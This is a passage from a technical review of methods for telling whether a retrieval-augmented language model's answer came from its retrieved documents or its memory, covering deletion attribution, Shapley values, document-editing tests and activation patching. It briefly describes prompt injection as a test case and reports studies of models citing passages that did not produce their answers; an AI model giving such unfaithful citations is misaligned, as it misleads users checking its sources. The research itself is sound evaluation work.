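Instructions about when to decline have a large effect on measured recall. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B questions with documents that didn't contain the answer and counted how often it answered correctly anyway, which they call "recall from parametric memory". Their prompt told the model to reply "NO-RES" if the answer was missing. When they removed that instruction, the recall rate went up in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model. Changing the prompt didn't change the weights, so the test with the instruction had underestimated what was in them.

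Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asked eight models questions about well-known and obscure entities without giving them documents. ChatGPT said it didn't know 11% of the time, compared with 0.5% for GPT-4. Some of that gap may reflect caution rather than ignorance. Xie and colleagues discarded the "don't know" replies but kept the wrong answers, reasoning that those are also stored in the weights. That seems right, so a closed-book failure can show that the model remembers a different answer rather than none.

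The phrasing of the question seems to matter little. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. The direction of the question matters more. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked in the order of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse, as in "Which country has Kampala as its capital?" Letting models trained to reason do so before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Testing memory with reasoning turned off will therefore underestimate what a RAG system can recall from memory with reasoning turned on.

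Whether a fact counts as known also depends on how many answers are sampled and how many must be correct. Suppose the model answers correctly in 40% of independent closed-book attempts. A test with one attempt would count the fact as known 40% of the time, and a test that accepts any success in three attempts would do so 78% of the time. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers and require more than half to be correct, which the model would achieve for this fact only 17% of the time. They also require a model to pass on four different questions before they count a fact as known, but they count it as encoded if the model passes either of two tests. Brink and colleagues use a more lenient rule, a success on any of three prompts, and describe it as an "operational proxy" for memory. Showing that a model reliably knows a fact would require a stricter rule.

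Random sampling also makes paired runs less useful. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time with or without the document, the document makes no difference to its chances. Yet a single pair of runs will put the question in the "only open-book" cell 16% of the time and in the "only closed-book" cell another 16%. Some of the 35 questions in the example, and perhaps all five that the model answered only closed-book, could be noise of this kind. Always choosing the most probable token avoids this noise, and averaging over many runs reduces it.

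A correct closed-book answer may also be unstable. Xie and colleagues had each model write a short passage supporting its closed-book answer, then gave the passage back to it as evidence and asked the question again. The models still changed between 0.7% and 16.6% of their answers, depending on the model and question set.

Scoring can make a closed-book test understate or overstate what a model knows. A strict comparison with one reference answer will reject a correct synonym. Partly for this reason, *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that accepts legitimate synonyms and gives credit for partly correct answers. Lucky guesses inflate the score, which is a serious problem for questions with few possible answers. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that Xie and colleagues also used, the small model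 Vicuna-7B got 55% right closed-book. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew only 10%, because guessing on the other 90% would have added 45 points. More than four in five of its correct closed-book answers would then be luck. If it also got those questions right with a document, a researcher relying on the closed-book result would wrongly conclude that it already knew the answers.

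## Removing the document or the memory

A closed-book run removes every document and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Attribution methods based on deletion are more precise because they remove selected parts of the prompt and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, gives each passage this score:

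score = log *P*(answer | full prompt) − log *P*(answer | prompt without the passage)

The software runs the model on the shortened prompt and calculates how probable the original answer would have been, without generating a new one. The score is the drop in the natural logarithm of that probability. If deleting a memo lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.05, the memo scores 2.9. If deleting the page about Uganda lowers the probability of "Kampala" from 0.95 to only 0.93, the page scores 0.02.

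Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence at a time and measure how far the probabilities of all possible next words shift. They treat the sentence with the largest shift as the source, and report that this is about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods. However, they count a choice as accurate if the dataset marks that sentence as supporting the answer, which doesn't show that the sentence caused the answer. The method also selects a sentence for every answer, even if the model recalled the answer and every shift is tiny.

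### Deleting passages at random

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for each sentence, which is slow for long documents. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes many sentences at once:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete each source with probability 1/2 and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this at least 32 times with new random choices.
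3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear model that predicts them from which sources were present.
4. Use each source's weight in the linear model as its score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to identify two responsible sentences among 98.

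ContextCite works well when the model can't get a source's information from anywhere else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A model can't recall an instruction that an attacker has just written, so deleting the text removes its effect.

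They also describe two limits that matter for the Kampala question. When many sources contain the same information, the answer changes only if all of them are missing, which a linear model can't represent. A source that supports the answer can also get a low score if the language model already knew the fact and did not rely on the prompt.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that when an answer comes from training, the method will attribute it to no part of the prompt. That may well be true, but an answer with no attributed source need not have come from training. The model may have copied it from a page but could have produced it from memory if the page had been removed.

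A simplified calculation shows how much repetition lowers the scores. Suppose five passages each give the capital, the model has no memory of it, and the answer counts as 1 if it appears and 0 otherwise. Without the LASSO penalty, each passage gets a weight of 1/16, because it makes a difference only when the random deletions have removed the other four. With *n* such passages the weight is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so a fact that appears more often in the prompt can look less important.

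### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which averages what a source adds over every possible order, divides credit differently. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use it to choose which retrieved sentences to keep. For a set *N* of *n* sources, where *v*(*S*) is the value of having only the sources in *S*, source *i* gets

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

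The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. Each of the five interchangeable passages comes first in a fifth of the orders and adds nothing in the rest, so each gets 1/5, whereas leave-one-out gives each 0. Chen and colleagues report the same contrast for duplicated sentences, although on their ordinary benchmarks leave-one-out could be faster and more accurate because it doesn't depend on random sampling.

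Let the document and the memory be the sources, and let *v* be 1 if the model answers "Kampala" and 0 if it does not. If either source alone is enough, the document adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The memory's value is also 1/2. Leave-one-out gives both 0, because it removes each source from the full set, and the remaining source is still enough.

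| What the answer needs | Leave-one-out (document, memory) | Shapley value (document, memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both sources | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| The document only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Shapley values avoid the misleading zeros, but a score of 1/2 for each source can mean that either source is enough on its own or that the model needs both. Using the two methods together would remove that ambiguity but would not distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because both scores depend only on which combinations of sources produce the answer.

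The table also assumes that someone can delete the memory. Attribution software deletes only text, so the memory stays during every run. If the memory is enough by itself, *v* is 1 even for an empty prompt, so no document adds anything and the page's score is 0 under leave-one-out, ContextCite and Shapley values. Working in log-odds, as ContextCite does, helps if the page and the memory each strengthen the answer. It doesn't help if one source blocks the other and the two would produce equally strong answers.

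*Shapley Context Pruning* uses a network with 3 million parameters to estimate the value of each set of sentences, without involving the language model. Chen and colleagues avoided fitting the network to any one language model because a sentence's importance depends on what that model has already learned. This is sensible for choosing sentences useful to many models, but the resulting scores can't be used to determine how a particular model produced an answer.

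### Scoring the same passages before and after training

If a model's memory is part of the baseline, teaching the model a fact should lower the scores of passages that state it. Trinh and colleagues compared attribution scores before and after fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts.

They used three models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) and 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training collection and three from the held-out one. They also asked the questions without passages to check that the models had learned something. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

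They then compared four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. AttriBoT is a faster approximation of leave-one-out. TracLLM searches through groups of passages and scores them by what they add to an empty prompt and what is lost when they are removed. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for each passage.

After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, which is expected if the models could now answer without the passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

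Fine-tuning changed the order of the passages a good deal. Trinh and colleagues measured how well the rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and the top places count most. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 for every combination of method and model. Two random orderings of six passages would score just under a third, so the lowest results are close to chance.

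It is less clear that the models' new knowledge caused the reordering. When a model no longer needs any of the passages, all the scores may be close to zero, so small fluctuations can decide their order. Fine-tuning also changes more than the facts a model knows. TokenShapley's scores barely shifted, yet its rankings agreed no better than 0.42 to 0.46. Repeating the comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the reordering comes from fine-tuning itself.

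The choice of questions helps to explain why the same methods did little better than chance (0.52 at best) at labelling passages "in-weight" or "in-context". The adapted methods were based on the assumption that if removing a relevant passage barely affects the answer, the model's memory probably covers it. For this test, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original, answered correctly without passages. Because the fine-tuned model could answer every question without a passage, removing a held-out passage might have no more effect than removing one from the training collection.

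### Whether a faithful score should stay the same

Trinh and colleagues interpret the changed rankings as a failure of the methods. They argue that a passage which contributes to an answer "still contributes whether or not the same knowledge is present" in the weights, so a faithful score should not change when the model learns the fact.

Their argument depends on the difference between the effect of a passage's text and the role of the knowledge it carries. In their example, a user asks about pandas, a Python library, and a retrieved passage correctly states that a command works in version 1. The model's memory may already contain this fact. Deleting the text then has little effect, even though the answer is right because of the knowledge in it. They worry that a system might discard the passage because of its low score and leave the user without the evidence needed to check the answer.

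That is a good reason not to discard passages on the basis of deletion scores alone, but a weaker reason to expect a causal score to stay the same. Suppose a model can't produce Uganda's capital from memory and copies "Kampala" from a page. After fine-tuning, the model might still copy the word, with its memory as a backup. The answer would still come from the page, so a score meant to identify the source should remain high. But the model might instead begin to recall the word and stop using the page, in which case the score should fall.

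The premise therefore assumes that learning a fact doesn't change how the model answers questions about it, but whether it does is part of what a provenance test should determine. If the score measures the role of the knowledge, it can stay constant without that assumption, since the fact that Kampala is the capital matters equally wherever the model got it. But such a score doesn't show whether the fact came from the page.

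A score meant to show what would happen if the page disappeared should fall in both cases, because the answer no longer depends on the page after fine-tuning.

### How well deletion predicts resistance to an edit

Abbas and colleagues tested deletion scores the same way they tested their own detector, by how well the scores separate claims that kept the original value after an edit from claims that followed the edit. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

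| Method | AUROC | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.507 | Qwen2.5-7B only |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 to 0.667 | six |
| Removing all the passages | 0.619 to 0.751 | six |

ContextCite's result comes from 64 random deletions per claim. Only 35 claims from Qwen2.5-7B kept their original value, so the estimate's 95% interval is wide, from 0.413 to 0.605. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims, too small a difference to rank the two methods.

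Abbas and colleagues say the results are weak because deleting a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, rather than forcing the model to choose between two of them. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same date, its probability hardly falls, whichever source the model used.

Removing all the passages probably does better partly because it also removes repetitions of the date. Measuring only the disputed date, instead of averaging over the whole sentence, raises the mean AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. But this version is their detector, which measures what is stored in the model's memory rather than what the model used to produce its answer.

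A model can use a passage and still keep its answer when the passage is edited, so a deletion score that disagrees with the labels could be correct about the original answer. Even so, these results give little reason to treat a low deletion score as a sign that an answer came from memory.

### Copies within the prompt

The same problem arises between two passages, and it is easier to study there because a researcher can delete both. Trinh and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning suggest that passages overlap a good deal. Given only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest, the model achieved 57% of the accuracy gain it got from all six. When that passage alone was removed, the model lost only 7% of the gain.

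*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition in long documents with charts, tables and text. One question asks what share of voters had seen more "mudslinging" than in past elections. The answer, 92%, is in a chart on page 7 that the dataset lists as the evidence, but it is also in the text of that page and twice on page 34. In a sample of 154 questions, 19.5% had at least one copy of the answer outside the listed evidence. An AI model annotated the sample, and two human reviewers who checked part of its work found that it had missed some copies, so the true share may be nearer a third.

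One study gave four models six pages at a time and covered either the listed evidence or every known copy of the fact. When another copy was available, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct after the listed evidence was covered. Only 20% to 53% stayed correct when all the copies were covered. A test that covered only the listed evidence would therefore have missed that 41% to 56% of the correct answers depended on the fact being in the pages.

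Memory can't explain much of this. Without any pages, three of the models answered fewer than 1% of the 154 test questions correctly, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8.9%. The samples are small, since each model correctly answered only 25 to 32 questions with copies. Some answers also survived because the value was still visible in a picture, which would make the measured effect too small.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When the fact appeared only once, the block containing it ranked 2.7 on average. When there were copies, the listed block ranked 13.0 on average and scored about a third as high. All the copies together scored about as much as the single block did, so ContextCite had divided the credit among them.

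These problems can also distort tests of attribution methods. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for locating evidence in documents, selects evidence by covering parts of a page and keeping the part that most affects the answer when covered. Among the questions that Yuan and colleagues could check, the benchmark kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies. It therefore underrepresents the cases that are hardest for deletion methods.

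Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, hold that repeated information should not receive extra credit. Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by how much information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. In their example, two people tell someone looking for a café to turn left, and the explanation should mainly credit the one who spoke first.

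The definition doesn't achieve this. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two passages that are exact copies both score zero, because neither provides anything the other lacks. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of existing passages unchanged. These claims conflict, because adding an exact copy of a useful passage would reduce that passage's score to zero. In their test on 30 prompts with GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical average results.

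When a prompt contains several copies of a fact, covering all of them can show whether the answer depends on that fact. Yuan and colleagues distinguish this from finding out which copy the model read. If two regions state the same fact, covering either or both "cannot reveal which one the model used". The page about Uganda and the model's memory present the same problem, with the added difficulty that the memory is hard to cover.

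### Looking for a run without the memory

Several methods approximate a run in which the model has the document but no memory of the fact. Each removes the memory but also changes something else.

The most direct comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning, with the original model standing in for the fine-tuned one without its memory. This works only for facts the original model did not know, and Trinh and colleagues' original models already answered 42% to 54% of the questions without help (some of them presumably by guessing). Restricting the test to questions the original model gets wrong reduces this problem. However, a fact learned in three rounds of training on a specialist collection may behave differently from one like Uganda's capital, which probably appeared in thousands of the model's training texts. Results for newly learned facts may therefore not apply to Kampala.

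Unlearning starts with the model of interest and tries to delete the fact. This risks damaging other knowledge, and it is hard to confirm that the deletion worked. The obvious check is whether the model fails the question closed-book, but a model can hold a fact that it can't recall without a cue, and a page about Uganda is a very good cue. The unlearned model might then answer "Kampala" from the page with help from its remaining memory, which would make the page look more useful than it is. If the procedure instead mainly trains the model to avoid the word "Kampala", the model may fail to give that answer even when the page states it, and the page's usefulness will be underestimated.

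Testing a model with invented facts doesn't require changing the model, and success is fairly good evidence that it could read "Kampala" from a page without remembering it. But the model has no memory of an invented fact, so success doesn't show that it reads the page when it could recall the answer instead.

Very recent facts are similar but real. A page about an appointment made last week can't have been in the training data of a model finished last year. The model may still guess correctly if the appointment was widely expected. It may also remember the previous holder of the post, in which case the page conflicts with the memory. A recent fact stops being useful for this purpose once a newer model has trained on it. One could ask the old and new models the same question, but they would differ in much more than that fact.

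### If the answer survives both removals

Suppose someone could erase Kampala from a model's memory without changing anything else. The model answers correctly when only the page or only the memory is removed, but fails when both are.

These runs would show that each source alone is sufficient. They would also let the calculation include the memory properly, which would make the page's Shapley value 1/2 instead of 0. But they would not show which source produced the answer in the original run, because both kinds of preemption give the same results.

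A removal that makes the model fail is more informative. If the model could no longer answer from the page after the memory was erased, then either it needed the memory to use the page or the page was never enough. In both cases, the memory would be a cause of the original answer under the but-for test.

The probabilities might also provide a clue when the answer stays the same. Suppose the log-odds of "Kampala" are 3 with either source alone and 8 with both. The higher figure would be evidence that both sources contributed, because it would be hard to explain if one had completely blocked the other. If the log-odds were 3 in all three runs, one source might have blocked the other, or both might have contributed to a signal that was already at its limit. Small differences between these figures would mean little unless the erasure had left the rest of the model unchanged, and none of the available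 substitutes for a perfect erasure can guarantee that.

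## Editing the document to contradict the memory

One can change the page about Uganda to name Gulu as the capital, rather than removing the page, and ask again. If the model answers "Gulu", it followed the page, and if it answers "Kampala", it must have used its memory. This seems to show where the new answer came from, but it doesn't show which source the model used in the original run, when the page and its memory agreed.

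Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, used this method on ATLAS, a model trained together with its own search system. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document, so that either source could have produced the answer. They then put a false name in the document and classed an unchanged answer as coming from memory. When the document gave Milan as the capital of Sweden, ATLAS usually followed it, and they concluded that the model relies more on the document than on memory when either could supply the answer. But ATLAS also answered "Milan" when the text said only that Milan became well known in Sweden, so an answer that matches the edited document does not necessarily come from a fact stated there.

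### How the editing test works

Abbas and colleagues turned the method into a protocol that can label hundreds of claims automatically. Their main tests used 800 factual questions per model, each with five retrieved passages.

1. The model answers the question from the passages and cites them.
2. The software looks for a number, often a date, that is in both the answer and the passages. It skips numbers that are also in the question, because it can't edit the question.
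3. It replaces the number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, it moves a date by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers again, using the edited passages.
5. If the new answer gives the false number, the software labels the claim "contextual" (from the passages). If the answer repeats the original number, the label is "parametric" (from memory). The software discards answers that give neither.

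For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 even though the edited passages gave the year as 1866, so its answer was labeled "parametric". When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered that it was released on June 29, 1967, so that answer was labeled "contextual".

| Model | Claims labelled "parametric" | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
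| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

The rate tends to rise with size among the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B has a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice as large. All six models are small by current standards, so these figures may not apply to the models behind commercial assistants.

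### What the test does well

Editing a page, unlike deleting it, makes the document and the model's memory supply different answers. Comparing two numbers then gives the label, so nobody has to judge what the model was doing. Editing also keeps the prompt almost the same, since the original and edited passages have the same length and subject.

Three annotators checked 120 sampled answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 82.8% of the cases that had one. This is reassuring about the edited run, but the annotators didn't judge the original run.

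The edited run is the one that matters to someone who maintains a document collection, because it closely resembles what happens when they correct a page.

### Clues left in the passages

The first version of the protocol edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and if a model read 2016 from the title, its answer would be labelled "parametric". Depending on the test, 31% to 95% of the claims first labelled "parametric" still had the original value visible in a title or the question. Correcting this lowered the rate of "parametric" labels from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

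Replacing a value everywhere it appears can still leave indirect clues to the original. If a page says that Gulu is the capital of Uganda but also that the capital is close to Lake Victoria, the second detail gives a model some evidence against the name. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes a large disagreement between earlier studies to this kind of incoherence. Models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in a study that swapped names in existing passages. They followed the passage about 96% of the time in another study, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

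### How far the false date is from the true one

Abbas and colleagues also repeated the test on two models with smaller and larger changes to the dates.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This is a serious problem for drawing conclusions about the original run. The model gave its original answer before the software chose a false date, so how far the date later moved can't affect where that answer came from. Yet the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims labelled "parametric" more than triples from the smallest date change to the largest. At most one of the three rates can be the share of original answers that came from memory, unless the whole rise is due to differences in which answers the software discards, which seems unlikely.

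A better explanation is that models are more likely to adopt a plausible date than an absurd one. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found a similar effect when they told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge but gave it passages anyway. The model was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. In one of their examples, the answer in a model's memory is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and the implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

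Abbas and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they say "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the measure better than provenance does. They suggest that changes of 2 to 5 years come closest to measuring provenance, because a model that rejects such a date isn't simply showing good judgement. That is sensible, but even a small change doesn't reproduce the original run. With no change, the two sources give the same number again, and the test has no result.

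### Answers that give both dates

Some answers from Qwen2.5-14B don't fit either label. When it was asked when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired and given passages with the year 2029, it answered 2029 and added that this could be an error in the information provided. In 25.7% of its records, the model gave both values and objected to the source. Llama-3.1-8B did this in 0.9% of records, and the smaller Qwen models almost never did.

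The protocol's stated rule is to discard answers with both values, but the published rates include these as contextual because they assert the false one. Excluding them would raise the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%. The annotators also often disagreed with the software's labels for these answers. A majority of annotators differed from the software on 20 answers, 15 of which followed the passage while objecting to it. The annotators attributed those 15 to memory.

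It is hard to say which of them is right, because the model plainly used both sources, and a test with two labels cannot classify such an answer. The model took one date from the passages and must have drawn on its memory to notice that the date was wrong.

### The assumption needed to get back to the original run

We can draw conclusions about the original run only if we assume that the source the model follows when the document and its memory disagree is also the one it used when they agreed. The table shows what happens to the Kampala example without this assumption.

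| Source of "Kampala" in the original run | Label if the model follows the page in a conflict | Label if it keeps its remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| the page | document (correct) | memory (wrong) |
| memory | document (wrong) | memory (correct) |
| both | document (incomplete) | memory (incomplete) |

Ordinary behaviour could produce either wrong label. A model might take its answer from the original page but keep that answer when the page is edited, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Or it might recall "Kampala" from memory but switch to the edited page's answer, much as a person might trust a departure board over their memory of a train time.

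Some algebra shows how much this matters. Ignore answers that used both sources, and let *m* be the share of original answers that came from memory. Let *a* be the share of those that keep their value after the edit, and *b* the share of document answers that keep theirs. The measured rate *r* is then

*r* = *m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·*b*

The assumption amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which makes *r* equal to *m*. For Qwen2.5-7B, *r* is 8.2%, but we can't conclude from this rate alone that *m* is also 8.2%. The rate would be about the same if half the original answers came from memory and the model gave up five out of six of them when the passages disagreed, or if every original answer came from the passages and the model rejected 8.2% of the edits as implausible.

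Brink and colleagues' objection that such tests conflate where an answer came from with how a model resolves conflicts applies here. A model has to choose between the document and its memory (or report both) only when they disagree, so whatever process makes that choice may never run when they agree.

Some evidence supports such a process. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama3-8B. The classifiers distinguished runs with a contradicting passage from runs with an agreeing one about 90% of the time, and were most accurate at the model's 14th layer. Classifiers that predicted which source the model would follow were most accurate slightly later, at the 16th. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. The timing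 is only suggestive, since a classifier can read information that the model never uses, and passages with swapped names may be unusual in other ways. The objections that Qwen2.5-14B writes are simpler evidence, because nothing in the original passages would have prompted it to warn about a wrong date.

Whether a model follows a contradicting text also depends on whether the model has already answered and on how the text is worded. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.5 followed a single contradicting sentence 98.4% of the time, but only 84.0% of the time if it had first given its own answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 99.1% to 85.1%. Wording matters even more for some small models. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims, such as that grass is purple, worded either confidently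 ("definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. It followed the confident claims 90% of the time and the rumours 14% of the time.

The same study partly supports carrying results between cases where the text and the model's memory conflict and cases where they agree. Shih and colleagues first measured how authoritative wording changed a model's internal values when the text agreed with its memory. They then swapped those values between confident and doubtful prompts that contradicted its memory. The swap reproduced 30% to 68% of the wording's effect, depending on the model. So something that influences how a conflict is resolved is already present when the sources agree. But it reflects how authoritative the text sounds, and a model can encode that without taking its answer from the text.

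However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that some internal components that seemed to promote the document's answer, and others that seemed to promote the remembered one, can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Removing the conflict altogether might therefore also make them switch.

The assumption could still hold for many claims. A model that keeps its answer against a plausible, well-written correction probably has a strong memory of the fact, and may well have used that memory in the original run. But none of the experiments so far checks this, because that would require knowing independently where the original answer came from.

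### Citations on answers from memory

In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims labelled "parametric" had a citation. For claims labelled "contextual", it was between 93% and 98%. A citation marker is therefore almost no help in telling the two apart. (The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds.)

These figures come from the edited run, where the citations on parametric claims were wrong. The answer that dated the Seljuk Empire to 1037 cited two passages, but the software had removed 1037 from both. A reader who opened them could have noticed that the date was missing. In the original run, the same passages might have given 1037, and the reader would have found nothing wrong.

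This difference also affects how to interpret another of their results. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at separating the two labels. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with its answer when it answers from memory. That would explain the original run well, but in the edited run the passages contradict the answer, so a competent checker should have caught the mismatch. These checkers seem to be bad at detecting a changed date.

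### Moving a citation without changing the answer

A different kind of experiment tests the citation directly and leaves the supporting evidence in place. Wallat and colleagues ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took a short phrase from a cited answer, added it to an unrelated document, and asked the question again. In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage, along with the two it had cited before.

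Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages leave out answers in which the original phrase did not reappear. Counting all 702 cases with a relevant document would lower the 57% to 39%.

Khan and Bhuyan later repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the planted words. They took four words from the model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger. After they added the four words to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

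| Question set | Citations that moved to the planted passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they call exploratory because they had not planned to pool the data. Adding up the counts in the table gives 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%. Both rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. This may be partly because Command R+ could add the altered document to its existing citations, while Qwen2.5-7B had to give exactly one citation per sentence and so had to drop the original to cite the altered one.

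The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate without planted words is 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited. The rate with planted words is between 79% and 90%, which would look alarming without that comparison. If only citations attached to the claim in question count, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

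The paper also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, since an agent gets the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites.

Both studies interpret this behaviour as post-rationalisation. The experiments show that matching words can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the model could have taken "Heath Ledger" from the Ledger article both times and then cited the wrong document. These rates therefore concern citations and don't compete with the estimates from Abbas and colleagues, which concern the answer.

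Khan and Bhuyan mention that citing the cartoon summary could also be a clumsy way of following the prompt's instructions to answer only from the passages, since the summary contained the words of the claim after the planting. Wallat and colleagues tested something similar by giving Command R+ only the altered document. It reproduced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had documents it had originally cited. The planted words may therefore sometimes have helped produce the new answer, though the model could also have recalled it.

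Wallat and colleagues point out that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states, as van Dort and Heuss did for citations. Even a citation that stays the same when text is added is weak evidence that the model used the passage. The model may have recalled the answer and cited the passage whose wording matched it best, which would often be the one that supports it.

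## Intervening on the model's internal pathways

When the page about Uganda agrees with the model's memory, overdetermination and both kinds of preemption produce the same answer in every run. They differ only in what happens between the prompt and the answer, so a test to tell them apart has to change something there.

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word of the prompt to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information held at each word. A head might copy "Kampala" from the retrieved document to the end of the prompt, while MLPs at the word "Uganda" supply the same answer from the model's weights. Each layer adds its results to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next word.

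### Copying values from one run into another

Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's values with the saved ones.
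3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other components.

A component that changes the answer processes something that differs between the prompts, in this case the landmark. Ablation is less precise because it removes everything the component carries.

Patching can go in two directions. Suppose a clean run gives the right answer and a corrupted run, on an altered prompt, does not. Copying a component's corrupted values into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the component is needed for the right answer, while copying its clean values into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore it.

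Noising and denoising can each miss components that matter. Suppose one component copies "Kampala" from the retrieved document, another recalls it from the model's memory, and either is enough to produce the answer. If we corrupt only one of them, the other still supplies the answer, so noising finds neither. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one brings the answer back.

Suppose that one component carries the country in the question, another carries what the question asks about it, and the answer needs both. The corrupted question is "What is the currency of Kenya?" Restoring only the country gives "Ugandan shilling", and restoring only the other component gives "Nairobi". Denoising therefore finds neither component. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one makes the answer wrong.

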